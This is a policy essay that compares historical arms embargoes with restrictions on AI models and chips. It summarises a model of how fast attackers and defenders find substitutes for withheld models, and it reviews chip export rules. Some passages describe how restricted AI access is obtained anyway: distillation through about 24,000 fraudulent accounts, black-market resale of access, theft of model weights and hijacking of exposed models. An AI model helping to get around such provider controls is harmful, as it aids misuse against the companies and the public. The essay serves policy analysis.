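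Attackers damaged, sank or captured at least 29 tankers bound for the Republic during the war, and insurance rates for tankers in the Mediterranean quadrupled in the summer of 1937. In the Democracy Now! interview *Fueling Fascism*, Hochschild could tie only one or two of the 29 cases directly to information from Texaco.

### Banks, dealers and the price of arms

The Spanish Republic had plenty of gold but needed banks to turn it into payments for weapons. Its diplomats complained that British banks denied it credit and held back its money. In one case, according to *Books*, the Independent's review of Gerald Howson's history of the arms trade with Spain, the Midland Bank in London deliberately delayed a transfer to Mexico that was meant to buy American-built aircraft for the Republic.

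It is less certain how much banks harmed the Republic overall. Martín-Aceña and colleagues note that it sold gold in Paris without difficulty. The Republic did not borrow in London, Paris or New York, and they leave open whether this was because bankers disliked it or because it chose not to. The finance minister sent the remaining 510 tonnes of gold to Moscow, perhaps partly because he feared that Western governments would block it. This made the Republic more dependent on the Soviet Union, which demanded payment in gold while Germany and Italy gave Franco credit.

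The two sides in the Spanish Civil War spent almost the same amount abroad. Martín-Aceña and colleagues estimate that Franco had about $760 million in foreign funds and the Republic $769 million. If both could have bought the same weapons with that money, the embargo would have made little difference.

Under the arms embargo in the Spanish Civil War, the Republic had to buy much of its equipment on the black market. Howson (1998), in *Historical notes*, writes that it paid huge bribes to ministers, officers and officials in one country after another. Prices were outrageous, and dealers often delivered junk or nothing at all. Howson, who worked from newly found documents, calls the Soviets the worst swindlers.

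Suppose one side pays the normal price and receives everything it orders. The other pays double, and a quarter of its orders never arrive or prove useless. For the same money, the second side gets three eighths as many usable weapons.

### How much the embargo explains in Spain

Howson concluded that the Republic had obtained only a small fraction of the arms it needed even for defence. Franco's supporters denied this shortage. In the 1960s and 1970s a series of Spanish books and articles claimed that the Republic had bought at least as much as Franco received from Germany and Italy, and that his troops had won because they were braver. Howson found that the figures given for the Republic's arms purchases were untrue.

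Historians also frequently cite the rebels' better use of economic resources as a reason for the Republic's defeat, according to Martínez Ruiz (2006) in *Guerra civil, comercio y capital extranjero*. This explanation has some merit, because in the first weeks of the war unions and local committees took over much of the government's power, and Catalonia and the Basque Country demanded more autonomy. But the charge that the Republic squandered more money than Franco rests largely on a 1940 report by Franco's finance minister. Martín-Aceña and colleagues corrected for inflation and for bills that Franco's side had put off, and found that the two sides spent similar amounts.

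Martín-Aceña and colleagues conclude that the Republic did not lose for lack of means, by which they mean money. This is compatible with Howson's account, which is about weapons, and he and they both blame the Non-Intervention Agreement. They also emphasise the Republic's defeats in the first year, especially the loss of the industrial north in 1937, and better supplies might have prevented some of these. The embargo was therefore probably a major cause of the Republic's defeat, though nobody can say whether the Republic would have won if it had been free to buy weapons.

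In *War and economics*, the later journal version of their paper, Martín-Aceña, Martínez Ruiz and Pons (2012) suggest more generally that the outcome of a war does not depend on the sides' starting positions. One war is little evidence for such a general claim, and the claim fits Ethiopia badly.

Historians also disagree about Britain's motives. Howson thinks the British ran the embargo in a way that hindered deliveries to the Republic while letting Franco's through. *Ensuring Benevolent Neutrality* (Ramsay, 2019) explains the policy as part of Britain's appeasement of the dictators rather than as hostility to the Republic. Either motive would have had the same effect on the Republic's supplies.

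### Palestine in 1948 and Kashmir in 1965

In the first Arab-Israeli war, the arms embargo most harmed the side that started with more heavy weapons. Israel declared independence on 14 May 1948, and the armies of neighbouring Arab states entered Palestine the next day. They had artillery, armoured vehicles and combat aircraft, and Israel had very few of these. The United States had already stopped arms sales to the region in December 1947. On 29 May the UN Security Council called on all governments to send no war material to Palestine or to seven Arab states during a four-week truce, and it later extended the restrictions.

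Egypt, Iraq and Transjordan had no large arms supplier other than Britain and little industry of their own, so when Britain stopped its deliveries, Transjordan's army ran short of artillery shells. Israel made light weapons in small workshops but relied mainly on Czechoslovakia, which ignored the embargo with Soviet approval and sold it rifles, machine guns and fighter aircraft. Jewish agents also disrupted the Arab states' attempts to buy elsewhere, and in April 1948 they sank a ship in the Italian port of Bari that was carrying Czech rifles to Syria.

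Which side was defending in 1948 is still disputed. Israel was resisting an invasion, while the Arab governments said they were protecting the Palestinians, hundreds of thousands of whom had fled or been driven from their homes by mid-May. On either view, the embargo helped Israel overturn the balance of weapons that existed at the start of the war.

The United States suspended military supplies to both India and Pakistan during their 1965 war. Pakistan had sent armed infiltrators into Indian-controlled Kashmir in August, and India had sent its army across the international border towards Lahore on 6 September, two days before the suspension.

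Pakistan, much smaller than India, had equipped its forces largely with American tanks and aircraft, so it needed American ammunition and spare parts. India made many of its own weapons and also bought from the Soviet Union. The American cut-off therefore hurt Pakistan more. But Pakistan had started this round of fighting, at least in Kashmir, so the weaker side was not clearly the defender. A ceasefire on 23 September left little time for shortages to decide the outcome. In the longer term, the cut-off led Pakistan to turn to China for tanks and aircraft.

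| War | Arms already held | Own arms industry | Other suppliers | Access | Side hurt more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 1935–36 | Italy had far more | Italy: large; Ethiopia: almost none | Italy: few needed; Ethiopia: few found | Italy: by sea; Ethiopia: through colonial ports | Ethiopia |
| Spain, 1936–39 | Too little for a long war on either side | Mostly in Republican areas, but inadequate | Franco: Germany and Italy; Republic: Soviet Union and dealers | Franco: Portugal and the sea; Republic: dangerous seas and an unreliable French border | The Republic |
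| Palestine, 1948 | Arab armies had more heavy weapons | Israel: small workshops; Arab states: little | Israel: Czechoslovakia; Arab states: few | Ports on both sides; Israel also by air | The Arab states |
| India and Pakistan, 1965 | India had more overall | India: substantial; Pakistan: small | India: Soviet Union; Pakistan: later China | Ports on both sides | Pakistan |

Arms embargoes hurt Ethiopia, a weak defender, and the Spanish Republic, a defender that started with more resources than its attackers. The 1948 embargo hurt the Arab states, which had sent their armies in and were better armed at first. The 1965 embargo hurt Pakistan, which was smaller than India and had sent the first fighters. All of them needed foreign arms and had neither another supplier as good as their opponents' nor a comparable arms industry at home.

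### What studies of many embargoes found

Four wars picked for their contrasts can't show how often each result occurs. Tierney (2005), in *Irrelevant Or Malevolent?*, looked at UN embargoes in civil wars more generally and argued that states rarely enforce them, that they benefit suppliers willing to break the rules, and that they are unlikely to change the political positions of the people fighting. He also warned that enforcing an embargo on all sides can make things worse by shaping the war in "unpredictable and immoral ways".

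In 2007 Fruchart, Holtom and Wezeman of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, tested such doubts with two researchers from Uppsala University. Their study, *United Nations Arms Embargoes*, covered all 27 mandatory embargoes that the UN had imposed since 1990. They asked separately whether each embargo reduced the flow of arms and whether its target behaved better. Sixteen of the embargoes aimed to settle a war peacefully, and for these the researchers tracked battle-related violence and the implementation of peace agreements year by year. Five aimed to strengthen a legitimate government, and six dealt with global threats such as terrorism.

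Embargoes coincided with better behaviour by their targets in only a quarter of the annual observations. This share may overstate the embargoes' effect, because targets also tended to behave better when UN peacekeepers were present or when a target's leader suddenly lost power.

The study's findings on arms flows support the comparison of individual wars. Targets that had their own stockpiles or factories had less need to break the embargo. The state of Serbia and Montenegro, under a second UN embargo from 1998 to 2001, had enough weapons to arm itself and supply other embargoed parties.

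Neighbouring states also mattered a great deal. Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (2002) argue in *Sanctions Sans Commitment* that suppliers and neighbours can cut off the arms trade if they take part effectively, but that small arms are especially hard to stop. Vines found in *Can UN arms embargoes in Africa be effective?* that UN embargoes had mostly failed to keep weapons out of Africa, partly because some states lacked the capacity to implement them.

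Embargoes can still reduce fighting. Everett (2007), in *International law, Arms embargoes and the United Nations security council*, cites a battle in Mogadishu, Somalia, that ended in December 1996 because the militias had run out of ammunition. Somalia had been under an embargo since 1992, but it is hard to know how much of the shortage the embargo caused. Fruchart and colleagues found that seizures of small arms and ammunition in West Africa seemed to coincide with better behaviour for a while, but the fighting resumed once new supplies arrived.

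Later statistical work is more favourable to embargoes than Tierney was. In *Successful or Counterproductive Coercion?*, Hultman and Peksen (2017) compared battle deaths across Africa's internal wars from 1989 to 2005. Threats of an arms embargo were associated with more violence, perhaps because fighters tried to gain ground before it began, but embargoes in force were associated with less. This is probably the best evidence that even-handed embargoes can save lives, but it does not show which side gained. Killing may fall because both armies run short of ammunition, or because the better-armed one has already won.

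All such comparisons face a selection problem, because the UN does not choose wars at random. Of the 57 major armed conflicts between 1990 and 2001, only eight were under UN arms embargoes, according to Oxfam's *UN Arms Embargoes*. If the Security Council acts mainly in the worst wars, embargoes will look harmful even when they help. Suppose an embargo cuts the deaths in any war by a fifth, and the Council imposes one only where 10,000 people a year would otherwise die. Each war under embargo will still kill 8,000 people a year, far more than a small war that the Council ignores.

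Comparing the same war before and after an embargo can make the embargo look more effective than it was. The UN Security Council is likely to act when the fighting is at its worst, and some of that fighting would have died down anyway. Fruchart and colleagues looked only at targets that the UN had embargoed or threatened to embargo, so they had no comparable group of wars in which it had done neither. Researchers can adjust for the number of earlier deaths, but it is much harder to adjust for what diplomats expected to happen next.

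There is less direct evidence on which side an embargo favours. Vorrath (2024), in *UN Arms Embargoes under Scrutiny*, writes that when embargoes affect the parties unequally, they usually favour the militarily strongest. However, Vorrath set out to study how the UN designs and implements embargoes, not to measure their effects. Bosnia fits the claim, but the war of 1948 is a clear exception.

### Embargoes that take a side

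The UN can avoid some of these problems by naming the party it wants to disarm. Of the 27 embargoes in the 2007 study, eight applied only to armed groups outside the government. In the earlier formula, such an embargo is meant to reduce the attacker's capability *a* without reducing the defender's capability *d*. Tierney favoured reforming embargoes on a single party and using those that cover every side less often.

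During some conflicts, the Council has replaced an embargo on a whole country with one on armed groups in that country. It did this in Rwanda, Sierra Leone and Iraq, and Fruchart and colleagues note that the governments could then equip themselves to fight those groups.

Vorrath followed eight current embargoes and closely examined the four on Somalia, Libya, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic. In all four, the UN Security Council tried to cut off armed groups but eventually used exemptions to let the recognised government receive weapons or other military support. The governments increasingly want the embargoes lifted altogether, and Council members disagree about this.

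The exemptions also give rebels a new source of weapons, because government weapons often leave official stocks. If soldiers sell or lose a fifth of the rifles their government imports, and these reach the rebels, the rebels gain one rifle for every four the army keeps. They may gain more rifles this way than the embargo stops at the border. Strict controls on government stocks can reduce these losses, but the controls have become more controversial in the countries concerned and on the Council.

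Exempting one side from an embargo helps defenders only if the Security Council picks the right side. In May 1994 the Council imposed an arms embargo on all of Rwanda, where government forces and allied militias were killing the Tutsi minority. The government, which still held a seat on the Council, voted against the embargo. An exemption for the recognised government would have armed the people committing the genocide.

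## Who can obtain a substitute, and how fast

An arms embargo does most harm to the side that has no other good supplier. A similar argument applies to AI models, and Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns it into a mathematical model. In words, the argument is this:

1. Withholding a model delays only people who have no other route to a comparable capability.
2. Sophisticated attackers have several other routes. They can steal the model's weights, train a copy on its outputs, buy access through intermediaries or use a comparable foreign release.
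3. Many defenders lack most of these routes, because they have little money or because they obey the law.
4. Withholding a model can therefore delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers.

The conclusion concerns who waits longer for a substitute, not how much harm anyone does. It also leaves out opportunistic attackers, who seldom have the means to steal weights or train copies. A government could accept every step of the argument and still sensibly withhold a model to keep it from these attackers.

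More than 70 companies argued in a public letter in July 2026 that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers use, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The signatories included Nvidia, which sells the chips needed to run such models.

### Routes around a restriction

Theft is probably the route open to the fewest attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic rate at or slightly below level three on a five-level security scale, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), citing the Financial Times. A company at that level can withstand conventional break-ins but remains vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. The scale comes from a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies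 38 ways to attack model weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. A state, unlike a lone extortionist, seems to have a realistic chance of stealing a leading model, though none of this shows that anyone has done so.

Another route is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission, and say this has significantly shortened the companies' development times. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, China's commerce ministry denied the charge and said the United States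 had distilled Chinese models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three of the six companies together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but intermediaries do. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants resell access to Claude and ChatGPT. They advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward customers' requests through accounts registered abroad.

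Attackers can obtain foreign models without deception when the weights are public. Moonshot, one of the six accused companies, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, eleven days after announcing it. Defenders can download Kimi K3 too. A company that distils an American model and publishes the result gives both sides a substitute. The attackers' advantage must therefore come mainly from routes that a law-abiding hospital or bank cannot take, such as stolen weights and fraudulent accounts.

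Resources can also limit who can obtain a usable substitute. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so a small hospital can download the model but probably can't use it. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions on open-weight models most burden countries with little compute of their own, and push demand towards unsupervised channels.

### Earlier work on publication and on scale

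Much of this reasoning goes back to a dispute in 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. Two master's students soon replicated the model to show that withholding it was futile. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) write that such a dispute depends partly on "counterfactual possession", meaning whether an attacker or defender would obtain the knowledge without publication, and partly on whether they could absorb and apply it. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who can use a discovery but could not have made it. Commey's substitution rates quantify counterfactual possession.

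Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, partly because AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, which are harder to fix than software. They also doubted that defenders are always slower than attackers. A company such as Facebook, which has to prepare the defences for its own platform, employs many AI researchers and may well make the relevant discovery first.

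Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides gain capability together. In their simplest model of computer security, a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and repairs D. On average, the attacker has A × (1 − D/N) usable flaws left. If the system has ten flaws, that average is 1.6 when each side finds two, 2.5 when each finds five, 1.6 when each finds eight, and zero when each finds all ten.

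A restriction that reduces both sides from eight discoveries to five would therefore help the attacker, and one that reduces both from five to two would help the defender. In these examples both sides lose the same amount at the same time, but Commey asks what happens when one side recovers sooner.

### Waiting times

Commey compares how four policies affect sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and a large, scattered population of defenders. A developer can keep a model hosted and control who uses it, or give selected defenders early access and publish the weights later. It can also publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with minimal restrictions.

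In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers and defenders under controlled access each wait a random time for an adequate substitute. The waiting times are exponentially distributed, so the chance of finding a substitute in the next month is the same however long someone has already waited. If the substitution rate is λ per year, the expected wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute within t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

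When someone has several independent routes to a substitute, the rates of those routes add. Suppose an attacker would need four years on average to steal one (a rate of 0.25 per year), three years and four months to copy one (0.30), and two and a half years to get one from a foreign release (0.40). With all three routes open, the attacker has a combined rate of 0.95 and an expected wait of just over a year, while a defender who can only wait for the foreign release should expect to wait two and a half years.

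Commey's baseline uses a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means expected waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. He also discounts future access at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year, so access a year from now counts for about 70 per cent as much as access today. Someone who obtains a substitute at time T and keeps it has access worth e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years. The average over all possible waiting times is

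A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

For attackers this comes to 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09 discounted years. For defenders it is 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. Anyone who had the model from the start would get 1/0.35, or about 2.86.

Since A rises with λ, restriction gives attackers an advantage in access exactly when they substitute faster than defenders (Commey's Proposition 1). At his baseline the advantage is fairly small: 0.18 discounted years, or about two months. Both groups lose much more from the restriction itself, with attackers losing 0.77 discounted years of access and defenders 0.95. Because substitution times are random, defenders would still find a substitute first about 42 per cent of the time at these rates.

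### What release adds by a given date

A policymaker may care less about average access than about who can do what by a certain date. Release adds something only for people who would otherwise still lack the capability. The chance that a group still lacks it at time t is e^(−λt), so if the capability is worth q to that group, release adds

q × e^(−λt).

If the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, releasing it adds more, at every date, to whichever group is slower to obtain a substitute (Proposition 2). With q set to 1 and Commey's baseline rates, release adds 0.39 to attackers and 0.50 to defenders after one year.

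In the baseline itself, however, Commey assumes that the model is somewhat more useful for attack (q = 1.10) than for defence (q = 0.95). After one year, release still adds more to defenders (0.47) than to attackers (0.43), but at any date within about the first seven months it adds more to attackers. Attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, but in those months they have had little time to do so, and the model's greater usefulness for attack outweighs their speed. Anyone mainly worried about the months just after a new model appears could take Commey's figures as a reason to restrict it.

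### When release beats control

Commey next asks how fast sophisticated attackers would have to find substitutes in order for release to be the better policy overall. He first assumes that harm rises in proportion to capability. His formula for this threshold, Proposition 3, is easier to follow in slightly different notation. Let H be the discounted harm that sophisticated attackers would do if they had the model from the start. Let B be the net value of release's other effects, that is, the gains to defenders and ordinary users minus opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses.

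Controlled access prevents only a fraction ρ/(λ + ρ) of H, where λ is now the attackers' rate, because they eventually find substitutes. Release is better if B is larger than the harm that control would have prevented. When B is positive, this means

λ > ρ(H − B)/B.

Suppose H is 100, B is 40 and ρ is 0.35. The threshold is then 0.525, so release is better if attackers would need less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. If B is only 20, the threshold rises to 1.4, and that average must be less than about eight and a half months for release to be better. The attackers' speed doesn't matter if B is zero or negative, in which case control is always better, or if B is greater than H, in which case release is always better.

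In the extreme case, a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, so controlling the model prevents none of that state's harm and the choice depends entirely on B. Control can still be right if opportunistic misuse and lasting losses would outweigh what defenders and other users gain.

Proposition 4 is about how productive defenders are when many take part. Extra maintainers look after different software, in different languages and countries, so they can protect things a single laboratory would miss. If this effect is strong, B is larger and the threshold lower, provided that release brings in more working defenders than controlled access does. Commey's baseline easily meets this condition, but he assumes that release has more than five times the defensive reach of controlled access. Someone who expects most volunteers to lack the time or the chips to use a published model should assume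 a smaller difference.

### Who else gains from release

Commey treats opportunistic attackers separately because they have few substitutes. If their substitution rate, λ, is close to zero, e^(−λt) stays close to one, so releasing a model adds almost its full value to their capability, whatever the date. This is the main argument for control in his model. At baseline, the harm from opportunistic misuse under controlled access is 4 per cent of its level under minimally restricted release. Safeguards on open weights deter 62 per cent of such misuse, leaving more than nine times as much as controlled access does.

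It is easy to overstate the substitution argument by thinking only of foreign intelligence services. Shevlane and Dafoe warned against this, writing that researchers should consider all wrongdoers, not only the most capable. A state may be able to build or steal a model anyway, but many criminals cannot.

But a rate of zero may be too low. Underground sellers offer access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 per cent, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of another Financial Times report. Some promise a new account if the provider blocks the old one. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes criminals using AI models that other people have left exposed on the internet to launch attacks. If opportunistic attackers had a substitution rate of 0.5, release would add about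 61 per cent of the model's value to their capability after a year, rather than all of it.

Stolen access also strengthens the substitution argument, because the victims pay full price for the same tools. But it is a worse substitute than downloaded weights, because a provider can still monitor a stolen account and many attempts to misuse it will trigger the model's safeguards.

Release is also irreversible, which counts against it. Commey represents this as a one-time cost of 0.38 for open weights with safeguards and 0.52 for minimally restricted ones, in the same arbitrary units as his other costs and benefits. His baseline sets this cost at zero for controlled access. That favors control, because someone might break into the provider or a government might take over the decision about who gets access. Commey allows for such losses when he varies his figures.

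Even without opportunistic attackers or irreversible losses, different rates and levels of usefulness can reverse the result. The table shows what release adds after one year in the baseline case and in two of the boundary cases Commey chose to show where the argument fails.

| Case | Rates: attackers / defenders | Usefulness: attackers / defenders | Added to attackers | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
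| Baseline | 0.95 / 0.70 | 1.10 / 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Defenders substitute faster | 0.2 / 1.5 | 1 / 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Model far more useful for attack | 2 / 0.5 | 5 / 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

If defenders obtain substitutes much faster than attackers, release adds about 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders. This could happen when the defenders are mainly large technology companies and the attackers are small groups. In the last case, release still adds more to attackers because each attacker can do much more with the model than each defender can. Yet attackers obtain substitutes four times as fast as defenders in this case, so by the simple form of the argument release should mainly help defence. A model that is good at writing attack code but poor at producing reliable repairs might help attackers more in this way.

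Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) present a rival model in *The Oracle's Gambit*. They are also sceptical of equal release, because it gives defenders no head start and attackers have fewer steps to complete.

### The 2,048 combinations

For his full comparison, Commey drops the assumption that harm rises in proportion to capability and instead assumes that a large lead for attackers does disproportionately more damage than a small one. In the baseline case, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it after about 1.7 years. Immediate release with safeguards is a close second, controlled access is clearly worse, and minimally restricted release comes last.

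He then varied thirteen inputs together, including the substitution rates, opportunistic misuse, the effect of safeguards and the benefits to ordinary users, in 2,048 combinations spread evenly over ranges he had chosen. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6 per cent of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent. Like controlled access, the defender-first window begins by withholding the model from the public, so some period of restriction was best in about half of the combinations.

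These shares are not probabilities, because Commey picked the ranges to illustrate competing mechanisms and nobody knows how likely the values within them are. Changing the width of the ranges changes the shares, even if the facts stay the same. Controlled access is best at only 7.7 per cent of the points with narrower ranges, but at 32.3 per cent with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 per cent.

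Within these ranges, the speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes affects the ranking less than how many other people would misuse the model and how many would benefit from it. Controlled access is best at 25.3 per cent of the points in the quarter of the range where attackers substitute most slowly relative to defenders, and at 12.9 per cent in the quarter where they do so fastest, which agrees with the substitution argument. But the share rises from 2.5 to 38.2 per cent between the lowest and highest quarters of the range for opportunistic misuse, and falls from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent as the benefits of wider access increase.

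### How far to trust the model

Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find their substitutes independently, but a foreign release reaches both on the same day. Suppose such a release arrives at a rate of 0.60, and private routes add 0.35 for attackers and 0.10 for defenders. The total rates are still 0.95 and 0.70, so average access stays the same for each group. But both groups now get their substitute at the same moment in 57 per cent of cases, and the expected time during which attackers have the capability and defenders lack it falls from about 0.45 discounted years to 0.24. Assuming independence can therefore overstate the danger of restriction to defenders.

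It is also doubtful that the rates are constant. With a rate of 0.95, an attacker has a nearly 8 per cent chance of finding a substitute in the first month, and the same chance in the twelfth month if the search has failed until then. Foreign developers usually need some months to match a new model, so the real chance is probably lower at first and higher later. A short restriction may therefore delay attackers more reliably than the formula implies, and a long one less reliably.

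The rates also depend partly on policy. Better security at a laboratory makes theft harder. Anthropic argues that chip controls slow large-scale distillation because it requires advanced chips. Shevlane and Dafoe would ask a researcher what decision they want the whole field to adopt, and would not let them justify publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. One company can't control a competitor's release, but several governments acting together might be able to delay it.

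Another simplification in Commey's model is that a group has either an adequate substitute or nothing. In practice, a cheaper model might find flaws nearly as well as the restricted one but be much worse at repairing them, and a small organisation might be able to run it for only an hour a day. The baseline also assumes everyone can use open weights effectively as soon as they appear. When Commey adds delays after publication, immediate release with safeguards beats the defender-first window only if defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers do.

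The most serious limitation is the lack of data. Commey describes his parameters as illustrative and lists six unmeasured quantities. These include the time sophisticated attackers need to obtain an adequate substitute, the time defenders need to obtain one and use it legally, and the harm from attackers whom only a public release would enable. His baseline assumes that attackers obtain substitutes faster than defenders do. Reports of distillation and black markets make this plausible for some states and companies, but don't show that it holds for attackers and defenders in general.

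### Bosnia in the same terms

The model fits the start of the Bosnian war well, because the federal army's weapons gave the Serbs a substitute from the first day while the government had to wait for smugglers. It fits the rest of the war badly. The government's substitution rate was far from constant, since its route through Croatia closed for part of the war. The government also obtained some weapons but never enough, and a model in which a side either has access or lacks it gives the same result for 40 tanks as for 330. Garfinkel and Dafoe's approach, in which the amounts matter, works better here. People can also copy model weights without limit, whereas armies use up shells and lose tanks. And people can download weights the day they are published, which leaves no interval like the one in which the Serbs might have attacked before new tanks arrived.

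## Export controls on AI chips

Chip controls resemble an arms embargo more closely than other restrictions on AI do, because few factories can make AI chips and nobody can copy a chip like a file. Unlike the embargo on Yugoslavia, they apply to targets the United States chose. It restricted China in 2022, planned in early 2025 to ration AI chips across most of the world, and has since gone back to focusing on China and the countries through which chips reach China.

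### The rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of some advanced AI chips to China, citing national security. China said the Americans were trying to "maliciously block and suppress Chinese businesses", according to AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025).

The first rule mainly restricted chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, slowed the data exchange on its chips and kept selling them to China. Over the next year, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, both adapted in this way, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. It counts each H800 as equal to an H100, then Nvidia's leading chip, so the rule did little at first to reduce the arithmetic power that Chinese buyers could get.

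New rules in October 2023 closed this loophole, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) explains. The rules also covered more countries, including some in the Middle East, and foreign branches of Chinese companies. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of its H200 but a lot of memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running models. The 2023 rules therefore made it much harder for China to train models than to run them. The difficulty of training matters little to an attacker who already has a model and only needs to run it.

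Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but renting them in other countries appeared to be another way around the rules, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of American AI chips.

### The three tiers of the Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025. In *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*, Winter-Levy (2025) traces the rule to fears that Chinese institutions were renting chips abroad or building data centres through shell companies. The US government had been handling such risks through separate deals, one of which, with the United Arab Emirates, had taken months. The government wanted a standard procedure that would also keep the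 most important data centres in the United States and allied countries.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave broader reasons. It warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also said the world's AI should run "on American rails", which is as much a commercial aim as a security one.

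The rule's text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, divided the world into three tiers.

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 18 partners, including Taiwan, Japan, Germany, Finland and Norway | No cap |
| Middle | Most other countries, including Ukraine, Israel, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | About 50,000 per country up to 2027, with exceptions |
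| Arms-embargoed | China, Russia, Iran and others | Officials would normally refuse a licence |

The tiers did not match the level of danger that countries faced. Taiwan was in the top tier, but Ukraine, which was fighting off an invasion, was not. Among the NATO members that border Russia, the rule put Norway and Finland in the top tier but capped chip exports to Poland and the three Baltic states. Winter-Levy writes that almost two dozen NATO members were in the middle tier, but the rule's list of top-tier countries leaves out 19 of the 32 members.

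The lowest tier also included some weak governments with armed enemies at home. Somalia, Libya, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic are all on the US list of arms-embargoed countries. The UN eventually exempted these governments, at least in part, from its own embargoes on their countries, but the Diffusion Rule made no general exception for them. They probably lost very little in practice, because none of the four was building large AI data centres.

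The caps used a measure called total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800. From 2025 to 2027, each middle-tier country could receive chips with a combined score of up to 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. Officials would refuse further licences once a country reached its cap. Chips that arrived before 2025 did not count towards it.

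Several exceptions loosened the caps. Any buyer in a middle-tier country could import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the national cap. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its cap to 100,000. A trusted company in a middle-tier country could apply for its own allowance, which would rise to 320,000 chips by 2027. To qualify, it had to meet strict security standards and remove advanced Chinese chips from its supply chain, and its government needed an agreement with the United States.

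Large cloud companies from favoured countries could apply for a general authorisation to place up to 7 per cent of their computing power in any one middle-tier country and up to a quarter in all of them together. The chips they placed there, like those of trusted local companies, did not count towards the national cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

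### Would the caps have hurt defence?

It is hard to find a defence project that would have run into these limits. A Ukrainian ministry or Estonian drone company could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, spending about $50 million at roughly $30,000 per chip. That would be enough to run about 26 copies of Moonshot's Kimi K3, if the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for each copy are in the same class as the H100. A project that used up a country's entire cap would have cost about $1.5 billion in chips, plus buildings and electricity.

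Because all buyers in a country shared the cap, commercial data centres could in principle have used it up before the country's army needed chips. Suppose data centres had taken 49,000 of Poland's 50,000, and the Polish army then wanted 3,000. Officials would have refused a licence for the whole order. But the army could have bought 1,700 without a licence in one year and 1,300 the next, or rented chips from an American cloud company in the meantime.

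Larger civilian plans might have exceeded the cap. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Poland could not have hosted one within its ordinary allowance, although it could have signed an agreement with Washington or used a trusted company. If such limits had slowed the growth of a local AI industry, defence might have suffered later, but much less than it did from the shortage of heavy weapons in Bosnia.

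Governments in the region objected to their status and to the numbers. Poland's digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, complained publicly. The rule capped 17 of the European Union's 27 members, and the European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. A Polish company would have faced a limit that did not apply to its German competitor in the same single market. The White House said the favoured countries had interests aligned with America's and robust rules for protecting technology, but this did not explain why Spain met the standard and Poland did not.

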